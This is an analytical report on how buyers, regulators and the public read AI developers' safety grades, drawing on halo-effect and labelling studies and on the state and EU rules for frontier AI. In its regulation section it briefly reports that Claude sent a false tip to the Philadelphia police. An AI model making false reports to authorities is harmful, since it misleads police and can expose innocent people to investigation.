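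Raters with different cutoff dates can seem to agree or disagree when they have assessed different documents. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before version 3.0 appeared. The institute's B- for the company's framework is for version 3.0, which removed the old pledge. Anyone who cites both as evidence that Anthropic has a comparatively strong framework is combining ratings of two different versions.

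SaferAI also updates the ratings on its website, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so a percentage quoted without a date could refer to either policy. For a question about one practice, the date of the document matters more than the date of the rating. A manager who wants to know whether Anthropic still promises to pause can find out from the current policy, even if no rater has scored it yet.

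## How people read summary grades

Looking up a company's current policy takes time, so many readers will stop at the grade. The hospital's purchasing manager will then form a belief about outside testing that depends partly on how she reasons from the C+. She may make the mistake of letting the grade influence how she judges evidence she has read, or of answering an easier question than the one she was asked. She may also use the grade as a clue to something she cannot see, which can be sensible.

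### From a C+ to a belief about one practice

The halo effect is the tendency to judge separate qualities by an overall impression. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguished a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, people use the impression to guess at qualities they know little about, as when someone who likes a politician assumes his unknown views are agreeable too. In the strong version, the impression changes how people judge qualities they can observe for themselves.

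To test the strong version, the two psychologists filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent in English. He was warm and respectful towards his students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one of the interviews and rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale. The average rating was 5.48 for the warm interview and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm interview liked his accent, but hardly anyone who saw the cold one did.

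To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The students in the main experiment were unaware that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Most of those asked said it had not, and those who saw the cold version tended to believe instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

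The manager can show the strong halo effect only if she has evidence about a specific practice. Suppose she reads Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, in which the Future of Life Institute found no separate channel for complaints about senior executives. She might consider this omission minor if she knows that Anthropic has the highest grade, but serious in the policy of a company with an F. The wording would be equally weak in both cases, and she could have judged it without the grade.

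Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people often answer a difficult question by answering an easier one in its place, which is called attribute substitution. To find out whether outsiders tested a model before release, the manager would have to search a long report, but she can judge whether the company is one of the safer ones from the grade on the first page. If she records that judgment as her answer about testing, she has done so without needing any evidence about outside testing, and without asking how common it is or how closely it is related to the grade.

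Knowing what an overall grade measures may not stop people from misreading it. Kahneman and Frederick describe an earlier survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, including several who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much confidence in the results of small samples, although most of them could have found the right answers with a quick calculation. Similarly, a manager who knows that a C+ averages six domain scores could still treat it as a grade for testing when she is in a hurry.

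Inference about missing information differs in that the reader knows the grade doesn't report on testing but uses it as evidence about testing. In the hypothetical group of 100 developers, learning that a developer had a grade of C or better raised the estimated chance of outside testing from 40% to 67%. That adjustment is sound as long as developers with one good practice tend to have others. The weak version of the halo effect is the same kind of inference, but usually a careless one, because people seldom check whether the qualities are related.

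An outsider cannot tell from the manager's answer alone which of these has happened. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Attribute substitution* makes a similar point about job interviews. An employer might judge a candidate's competence by how pleasant the conversation was, but an outsider would need evidence about the actual decision to show that this happened.

One way to find out whether a reader is inferring or substituting is to tell her that none of the nine companies is known to have independent experts check its in-house safety evaluations. If she is inferring, she should now think the chance that Anthropic has such checks is close to zero, whatever its grade. If she is substituting the grade for an answer about the checks, she will probably remain fairly confident, because the company still has a C+. Testing for a halo effect requires hiding the grade. If she thinks less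 of the whistleblowing policy when she doesn't know whose it is, the grade was affecting her judgement of the text.

A summary grade can also leave an unfavourable impression. Anthropic's C+ was the best of nine grades, but a C+ is a mediocre mark in an American school. eWeek reported in its headline that no major AI lab had done better than a C+. Readers might underestimate Anthropic's practices if they saw only that headline, or overestimate them if they heard only that Anthropic came first.

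### When one good cue is enough

Relying on a simple signal can be reasonable. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) showed that a method called Take The Best, which ignores most of the available information, can be as accurate as one that uses all of it.

Their test question was which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person using Take The Best has heard of only one city, she picks that one. If she has heard of both, she considers the most reliable cue she knows, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If she knows of a team in one city but not in the other, she picks the city with the team and stops. Otherwise she moves to the next most reliable cue. She never adds cues together, so a lower-ranked cue can't overrule a higher one.

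The football cue was right 87% of the time when only one city in a pair had a team. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about Germany's 83 largest cities and tested them on all 3,403 possible pairs. Take The Best picked the larger city up to about 77% of the time. It matched or beat five methods that combined all the cues, including multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that weights each cue while allowing for its overlap with the others.

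By analogy, a busy manager who picks the supplier with the higher grade might choose as well as a colleague who spends a week on the full report. But the result depends on several conditions, only some of which the manager would meet.

The simulated people only had to say which city was larger, not estimate its population. Similarly, a grade can help the manager guess which of two companies is more likely to have had outside testing, but she may not be able to tell from it whether either has. That guess is not enough if her hospital requires such testing.

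The cue also has to be reliable for the question she is asking. The July 2026 scores allow a check similar to the one for football teams. The table below compares every pair of companies in which, according to the institute's evidence, one follows a practice and the other does not. It shows how often the company that follows the practice has the higher overall score. Random guessing would pick the right company half the time.

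| Practice | Pairs that differ | Higher score picks the right company |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed outside testing before release | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Published whistleblowing policy | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Published safety framework | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Published system prompts | 14 | 9 (64%) |

For most of these practices, the overall score is at least as good a predictor as having a football team is of a city's size. It is much less useful for predicting whether a company publishes its system prompts, because xAI does and five companies with higher scores do not. These percentages probably overstate how well the score predicts the practices, since the practices helped determine the score and there are only nine companies.

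A cue must also distinguish between the two options. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, so someone using Take The Best would look at another cue, such as whether each has published its whistleblowing policy. A manager who concluded from the matching grades that the companies were equally good on whistleblowing would not be following the method.

Take The Best also starts with the most reliable cue, which for a question about outside testing is the institute's evidence on outside testing. The overall grade comes later, for cases where the direct evidence is missing or the same for both companies. This part of the method is a reason against the manager's shortcut, because she would start with the weaker cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied people who had to answer from memory. The manager can look things up, so her information is scarce only if she has no time or the company has disclosed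 nothing.

AI developers also know which indicators raters use and can publish whatever earns marks, whereas cities don't acquire football teams to look bigger. A grade that is a good cue this year could become a worse one if more companies wrote policies mainly to improve their scores.

### Experiments with labels on AI products

The manager's C+ is a grade for a company, but most experiments on how people respond to AI ratings have used labels on individual products. These experiments are still useful because a product label, like a company grade, condenses several criteria into something a buyer can read at a glance.

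*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and sex, about a real label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation, developed the label, and auditors award it to digital services that pass a check against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each AI from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated each AI again, assuming it had been certified.

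After people saw a label, their average trust in the AI rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Their willingness to use it rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 for low-stakes ones. These modest increases may overstate the label's effect, because the same people gave both ratings and could easily guess what the researchers expected. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from being asked again.

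Unlike pass-or-fail certification, a safety grade has several levels. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested three-level labels on 102 people. They rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that showed low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with the level. Participants trusted unlabeled products about as much as those with an intermediate label, even though they had no information about the unlabeled ones.

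In the follow-up, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) used the same traffic light to summarise seven criteria from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which makes the label closer to an overall safety grade. The 100 participants, who lived in Germany or Austria, read a short description of each criterion. Pfeuffer deliberately did not explain how the criteria were combined or how well a product had to do to earn a green light. Each participant then rated 16 imaginary products. A quarter had no label, and the rest had a red, yellow or green light.

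Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green. Participants were also willing to pay more for products with better labels. Pfeuffer reports the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For trust, the factor was about 7 × 10²³¹ in favour of an effect. This makes it practically certain that the label affected trust in this experiment, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

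People therefore responded strongly to a summary without knowing the rule behind it. Their response was much the same whether the traffic light stood for privacy alone or for seven criteria. Pfeuffer tentatively suggests that such labels have an effect whatever their exact criteria. If so, a reader may react similarly to a "C+" whether the rater examined a company's conduct or only the text of its safety framework.

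The label did not affect opinions of the brands. Each product came with the logo of an invented company, and when participants later rated the logos, the data were about 25 times more likely if the labels had made no difference than if they had. People may keep their view of a product separate from their view of its maker, but participants had seen each logo with a label only once, and Pfeuffer points out that one pairing is rarely enough to change how people feel about a brand. The experiment also tested whether a product's label changes opinions of the company, whereas a reader of the AI Safety Index uses a company's grade to judge what it did with a particular model.

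Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting products with a green light more than other participants did and products with a red light less. Pfeuffer warns that this may partly reflect ratings that were already near the bottom of the scale. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people who know more about AI will pay less attention to a summary.

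### Listing the principles

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people imagined using AI systems with or without a certification label for trustworthy AI. It found that a more detailed label made people more trusting, although one might expect the added detail to make them more discriminating.

The first two studies recruited people through social media and direct messages, mostly in Germany, and asked them to imagine that a system called MyJob would decide whether they got a job interview. The third drew 846 people from a British panel, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and added low-stakes systems that recommended music and television series. The researchers separately measured what they call cognitive trust, which is belief in a system's competence, and affective trust, which is belief in its goodwill and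 integrity.

This table shows how many points the label added on seven-point scales.

| Study | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Listing seven principles | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Listing seven principles | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

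The second study probably overstates the effect. It used the same simple label and the same imaginary system as the first, yet the label added more than twice as much cognitive trust. The third study had the largest and most representative sample, and its label added less than a point on every measure. Its comparison group had also read that the system "has not received a certification label", so part of the difference may reflect suspicion of the uncertified system.

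In the second study, de Almeida and colleagues compared the two labels directly. The label that listed the seven principles raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple label, and affective trust by 0.41 points more. The principles were the European Commission's, the same seven that Pfeuffer's traffic light summarised. The list increased participants' trust by telling them which subjects the certifiers had considered, even though it did not describe how MyJob met any of the principles.

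A list of indicators next to a safety grade could have a similar effect. Someone who sees "pre-deployment external safety testing" among the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index might become more confident that a company with a C+ had such testing done, even though the same indicators are listed for a company with an F.

People who are used to certification labels may assume that a developer with a C+ passed every indicator. That inference is reasonable for a certified product, which had to meet the certifier's requirements, but a C+ is an average, so a developer can earn one without passing every indicator.

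The studies disagree about whether labels matter more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring, but people trusted AI less there to begin with, which left more room for an increase. de Almeida and colleagues found no difference between high and low stakes, even though participants saw job and university applications as more consequential than music. Neither result suggests that a label would influence a hospital's buyer less because patients could be harmed.

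### Products and companies without a label

Most AI developers have no grade from the Future of Life Institute, so it matters what readers assume about them. In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people treated an unlabelled product like one with a middling label. In the second experiment, trust in unlabelled products averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, and trust was about the same for products with a yellow light, the middling label.

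de Almeida and colleagues found that a labelled product can make an unlabelled one look worse. In their third study, everyone rated two systems. Some people saw one certified system and one uncertified, while others saw two uncertified ones. The second system, which was uncertified for everybody, got 0.30 points less cognitive trust from people who had been shown a certified rival, and they were 0.29 points less inclined to use it. Affective trust fell by only 0.13, which could be chance.

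These results are compatible because the participants had different information. Pfeuffer's participants saw no label and no explanation for its absence. De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that the system had not been certified, which suggests that it had failed certification or that no one had sought it.

The institute does not choose companies by how safe they are, so Cohere's absence from the AI Safety Index is not a judgement on its safety. If the manager sees Cohere on its own, Pfeuffer's results suggest she will assume it is about average, although SaferAI gave its framework 8%, the lowest score of the twelve. If a rival's sales representative tells her that Cohere "has no safety grade", she may trust it less, though she has learned nothing about its practices.

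### What people think a label guarantees

The evidence so far concerns trust in general. Fewer studies address the separate question of whether people believe that a label guarantees a specific practice.

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the four headings on the Swiss label before they ran their survey. Eleven said the definition of security covered what they had in mind, and nine said so for data protection. Only two said so for "fair user interaction", which on this label includes treating all users equally and not using their data to charge them different prices. Twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the interviews show that a buyer and a certifier can agree that a product is "fair" and mean different things by it.

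Of the 302 survey respondents, 214 said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had the label, but only 167 agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 47 respondents (16%) said they would be more likely to accept a labelled AI's decision without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns. Some interviewees had said the label did not cover accuracy, and a few feared that it might encourage blind trust.

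The closest evidence on how people infer a practice from a label comes from surveys about privacy policies. A website's privacy policy describes what the site does with visitors' data, which may include selling it. Joseph Turow, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, has repeatedly asked Americans what it means for a site to have one. In his 2003 report, *Americans and Online Privacy*, 57% of adults who used the internet at home wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites or companies.

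This belief persisted as people gained experience with the internet. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a 2015 report by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper, 65% of respondents did not know that a site with a privacy policy might share their information without their permission. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the wording changed and the second includes people who said they did not know. True-or-false questions also tend to draw some "true" answers from people who are guessing. But the same three researchers reviewed surveys from 2003 to 2015 in *Persistent Misperceptions*, a 2018 article, and found the misunderstanding throughout.

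These respondents took a document's name as a promise about a practice. Readers could easily do the same with "safety framework" or "whistleblowing policy". For example, a reader told only that xAI has a safety framework might assume that the company would hold back a model that exceeded the framework's thresholds, although those thresholds are largely non-binding.

Unlike a grade, a privacy policy is either present or absent. Evidence on graded scores comes from online shopping. In *Navigating by the Stars*, a 2016 article, Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared average user ratings with test scores from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, for 1,272 products in 120 categories. The ratings and test scores agreed poorly. The user ratings also failed to predict resale prices, and they were higher for expensive products and premium brands than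 the test scores justified.

Shoppers still gave the average star rating much more weight than the price or the number of ratings when they judged a product's quality. They were not cautious enough when the average came from only a few ratings. A reader of the AI Safety Index could make the same mistake, since as few as three reviewers may have graded a domain, and a company's letter grade doesn't show how many there were or how much they disagreed.

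The article's conclusion depends on treating Consumer Reports as the better measure of quality. Consumer Reports scores are also summaries, and users may notice things that laboratory tests miss, such as whether a pushchair is annoying to fold. The finding that shoppers paid too little attention to the number of ratings doesn't depend on that assumption, because an average from a handful of people is unreliable whatever it measures.

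### The experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies showed people an AI developer's overall grade and then asked what the developer does. Pfeuffer, de Almeida and colleagues, and Scharowski and colleagues measured trust in hypothetical products. There is no right amount of trust in such a product, so the experiments can't show whether someone who trusts it more because of a green light is well or badly informed. Turow's surveys asked questions that had right answers, but they did not involve a grade. Participants in all these studies were also mostly members of the public and students, not people who choose suppliers for a hospital.

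An experiment on developer grades could use the nine companies in the July 2026 index with their names removed, so that participants could not rely on their existing opinions of Google or Meta. One group would see a short description of a company without its grade. A second group would see the same description with the overall grade, and a third would see the six domain grades. Everyone would estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely the company was to follow each of several practices.

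The researchers would need to ask about practices with known answers, such as whether a company has published a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or its system prompts. Outside testing is harder to use because some of the companies have not said whether they had any. Participants could instead estimate whether a company has disclosed any such testing.

A simple way to score an estimate *p* is the squared error:

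error = (p − x)²

Here *x* is 1 if the company follows the practice and 0 if it does not, and a lower score means a smaller error. Someone who knows that two of the nine companies publish their system prompts, but has not seen the grades, might estimate a 22% chance for each company. xAI does publish them, so the error for xAI would be 0.61. Lowering the estimate to 10% because of xAI's F would increase the error to 0.81. OpenAI does not publish them, so raising the estimate to 60% because of its C would increase the error from 0.05 to 0.36. For safety frameworks, adjusting estimates to match the grade would usually reduce the error. The experiment could therefore show which practices people judge better with a grade and which they judge worse.

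It could also separate the three ways of reading a grade. To detect attribute substitution, the researchers would tell half the participants how many of the nine companies follow each practice. These participants would learn that no company reported a human uplift trial on the model that the institute examined. Participants who are making an inference should then give very low estimates for such trials at every company. Anyone who still gave higher estimates to companies with better grades would probably be answering a question about general safety.

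Researchers could test for a halo effect by giving every participant the same whistleblowing policy, telling half that it came from a company with a C+ and half that it came from one with an F. Participants would then say which protections the policy promises and how clearly. The questions have to be about the wording, because people could reasonably doubt that a company with an F will keep its promises. Any difference between the two groups' judgments of the wording would have to come from the grade. The researchers could then ask participants whether the grade had influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their students.

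Researchers could also show some people the C+ alone and tell others that it was the highest of nine grades. If the second group gave much higher estimates, journalists and raters would have reason to be careful about how they present the ranking.

The experiment would need only about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, if estimates varied about as much as the trust ratings for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey (a standard deviation of 31 points). It should include professional buyers, although they would be harder to recruit than the public. Any extra knowledge they have about how ratings work may not stop them from misreading a grade. The textbook authors who trusted small samples also knew better, and in Pfeuffer's experiment the label changed trust most among the people who felt most knowledgeable about AI.

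## What regulators, customers and the public can conclude

The harm from misreading a grade depends on what the reader does next. A regulator might decide not to examine a developer, a hospital might sign the wrong contract, and a campaigner might praise a company that has only rewritten a policy. The regulator can also check a developer's practices more easily than the others, because only it can compel the developer to answer questions.

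### Regulators

A state attorney general's office with enough staff to examine two developers might begin with the two with the lowest grades. The office would be assuming that low grades mostly reflect poor practices, that raters examine the same practices that the state's law covers, and that a company with a high grade is therefore less likely to be breaking that law.

The assumption about high grades is the most likely to be wrong. Under the new state laws on advanced AI, a company can break the law by departing from its own safety framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, so leaders who do this are still following the framework. If OpenAI removed that power, it would probably get a better grade, but overruling the group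 would then violate the framework.

Examining a careful company because of its low grade would waste some weeks of the official's staff time, but skipping a company because of its high grade could leave him unaware of a failed safeguard at a developer of some of the world's most capable models. He has little reason to take that risk, because by law the state receives documents that raters never see.

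California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model.

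Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. California exempts these summaries and reports from its public records law, so a rater cannot request them. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the removal and keep the full version for five years.

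A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to outside assessments but sets no minimum amount of testing. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. The attorney general might have had a case if Anthropic had broken that pledge in January, but could not enforce it after it was dropped.

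New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill text published by the New York State Senate closely follows California's but requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. They must also register with the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

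The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, even on companies such as Meta that refused to sign the Code. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, which received the lowest July grade, signed the Code in 2025, so the Commission may hold safety documents from Mistral that no rater has read.

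| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Framework and a report with each new model | Framework and a report with each new model | Summaries, where necessary |
| Documents for the authorities | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use, and a registration statement | Full framework and model reports |
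| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Open to signatories since 2025; the AI Act set August 2026 as the start of fines |

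The state laws would not cover every incident that worries the public. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, nobody was hurt, so the incident does not appear to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition requires death, injury, catastrophic harm or a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a broader remit because it can investigate any business practice that may be unfair or deceptive. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands that each ran to more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wants records on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News'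 *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

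The FTC can compare a company's marketing materials with its internal records to check whether the company did what it told its customers. Raters cannot do this, because they depend on what companies choose to disclose. Officials who can demand internal records will learn most from the areas where a rater found no information, since these gaps suggest which documents to request.

### Customers

Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager has narrowed her choice to two products, one built on a model from OpenAI and the other on a model from Google DeepMind. Both developers have a C. She needs one assurance, which is that outside experts have tested the version of the model the hospital will use. If she relied on the grades, she would be assuming that:

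- companies with the same grade are about equally good at outside testing;
- the testing that raters found for one model also took place for the model in her product;
- the testers looked for problems that matter to a hospital.

The assumption that the test results apply to her model is the most likely to be wrong, because the July evidence covers GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both companies have since released newer models. The assumption about what the testers looked for is also doubtful. Tests for hacking ability or deception are useful, but a model could do well on them and still misread a drug dose, so the hospital needs separate evidence of clinical accuracy.

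If she is wrong, the hospital could end up running a version that nobody outside the developer has examined, under a contract that gives it no right to leave. Asking the supplier is cheap by comparison. If replacing a supplier mid-contract would cost $200,000 and a few days of questions would cost $2,000, she should rely on the grade only if her confidence *p* satisfies:

(1 − p) × $200,000 < $2,000

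She would have to be more than 99% sure, assuming the supplier's answers are reliable. A grade of C cannot justify that much confidence about one version of one model.

She can't choose by the domain grades either, since both companies have a C+ for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet for that domain begins on page 27 of the full July report. It lists the outside testers and how long they had access. The companies' survey answers start on page 110, with those on outside testing starting on page 116. She should read both, because the sheet omits Google DeepMind's comment about late changes to its model.

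Next she should find the system card or model card for the model she would actually be buying. The summary of outside evaluators' involvement that SB 53 requires will be more recent than the grade, but it may not give the dates of the tests or say whether the model changed afterwards. She can then ask each supplier:

1. Which version of which model will our product use, and can you change it without our agreement?
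2. Which outside organisations tested that version, what did they look for, and when did they finish?
3. Did the developer change the model after those tests, and if so, did the testers examine the changed version?
4. Will you put these answers in the contract, give us notice before you switch versions, and let us leave if outsiders have not tested the new one?

A supplier that builds software on someone else's model may have to pass some of these questions on to the developer. A reply that the developer "takes external testing seriously" answers none of them. If one supplier names the testers, gives dates and accepts the contract terms while the other offers only general assurances, the manager has good reason to prefer the first, even though both developers have a C.

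New laws will make some of this easier. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will change vendor contracts and buyers' checks, although most of its duties do not begin until 2028. From January 2027, New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed registration statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That list will not be a safety rating, because the statements cover matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts.

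### The public

Most people cannot demand documents from a developer or negotiate a contract with one, but they can compare companies and press them to improve. Someone who shares the July grades hoping to make AI safer assumes that companies care about their grades and know how to raise them, and that whatever raises a grade also makes the company's conduct safer.

When the Future of Life Institute published its first safety grades in December 2024, its chair, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum that their purpose was to give companies incentives to improve. He hoped executives would treat the grades as universities treat the U.S. News rankings, which they may dislike but still try to climb. He also thought the grades could give safety staff more influence and resources, because the company's reputation would depend on their work. Without outside pressure, colleagues may see them as a nuisance.

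There is little direct evidence that AI companies respond to grades in this way. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition recommended that Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had already done, and Anthropic has since published it. The timing fits Tegmark's account, but California was also preparing new whistleblower protections, which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI had published its own policy only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement terms. The institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. xAI had returned earlier surveys but did not return the one that followed its D in December.

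Research on other industries shows that ratings can change conduct. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred companies that had received environmental ratings. Those with poor ratings later improved their performance on toxic emissions more than other companies did. The companies had to report these emissions to the US government, so better written policies alone could not have produced the improvement.

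Restaurant hygiene grades are a less encouraging example. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In a 2003 paper, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. But in 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader showed with better data that the finding about illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, and illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, though they had not changed their grading. Restaurants had improved on what inspectors measured, with no clear benefit to diners' health.

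AI developers could raise their grades more easily by rewriting a safety framework, for example, than by changing their conduct. One of the institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If the public takes a rising grade as proof of safer conduct, it may put less pressure on a company that has only improved its written policies.

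Better documents still have some value, particularly where the law makes companies follow them. If campaigners persuade a large developer to replace "may" with "will" in its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty when the company breaks the new promise.

Regulators, customers and the public are more likely to succeed if they ask for a specific practice than for a better grade. Outside testing by itself adds so little to the overall score that a company seeking a higher grade has little reason to start there. A campaign could instead ask OpenAI to let outside testers finish before its own staff use a model widely. That would give OpenAI a specific practice to change, and outsiders could ask the testers whether it had.

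### Ratings that would answer more questions

Ratings that reported practices separately could support more precise requests, but the extra detail would put some readers off. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) by interviewing 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showing them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels resembled the EU's energy labels, with colour-coded ratings for qualities such as accuracy and power use, plus a combined score.

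Interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, and more than 50 of their remarks described how labels could help with decisions. But 20 remarks showed confusion about how the combined score was calculated. One interviewee said, "I don't get how the value is included in the overall scoring." Some also misunderstood the separate ratings. One thought "robustness" meant that a model seldom made things up, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the labels were too technical for beginners and too shallow for experts.

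The interviewees were volunteers judging models rather than companies, so the study cannot show how common such reactions would be among readers of safety grades. It does suggest that adding detail is not enough unless the rater also explains what each item means. Interviewees proposed adding a second page of definitions and letting users set their own weights.

Custom weights would help an investor who cares more about governance than about current harms, but not the hospital's manager, who needs one particular practice and cannot accept another in its place. Even if she counted only risk assessment and current harms, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would tie, because each has one C+ and one C.

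The institute already publishes grades for each domain, which are more informative than the overall grade. OpenAI scores one step above Google DeepMind on safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, and the same in the other three domains. But a prospective employee could not tell from the difference between a C and a C- for governance that only OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy.

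A list that marks each practice as present, absent or unknown would. The one below uses the evidence from the July 2026 index.

| Practice | OpenAI (C) | Google DeepMind (C) | Z.ai (D-) | Mistral (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Present | Present | Absent | Unknown |
| Outside tests finished before wide internal use | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Unknown |
| Published safety framework | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
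| Published whistleblowing policy | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Marking a practice as unknown prevents readers from mistaking silence for an admission. It also gives a regulator or customer something to ask about.

Such a list does not show how well a company carries out a practice. A two-day test by one consultant and a three-week test by a government institute would both be marked as present, so companies might do the minimum needed to earn the mark. The choice of items may also affect what readers think about. The people Fischer and colleagues interviewed seemed to think more about resource use when the labels displayed power consumption than they had in the earlier, general discussion. Readers of a safety list might similarly forget about weight security if the rater left it out because the evidence was poor, so it would be better to include it and mark it as unknown for every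 company.

Minimum requirements address quality by specifying how well a company must do something to get credit for it. For example, a rater could refuse to pass any company whose outside testers had less than three weeks with the final version of a model. A pass would then be much stronger evidence about outside testing than a C is. However, a hospital and a bank might need different minimums.

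California may eventually set such minimums by law. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation that include safety and security standards, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Developers do not yet have to meet these standards.

None of these formats helps much if the claims are false. Independent audits address this problem. In the earlier example of companies that often overstate what they do, a credit raised a 50% estimate to only 67%. If auditors exposed three-quarters of the false claims, a credit would raise it to 89%.

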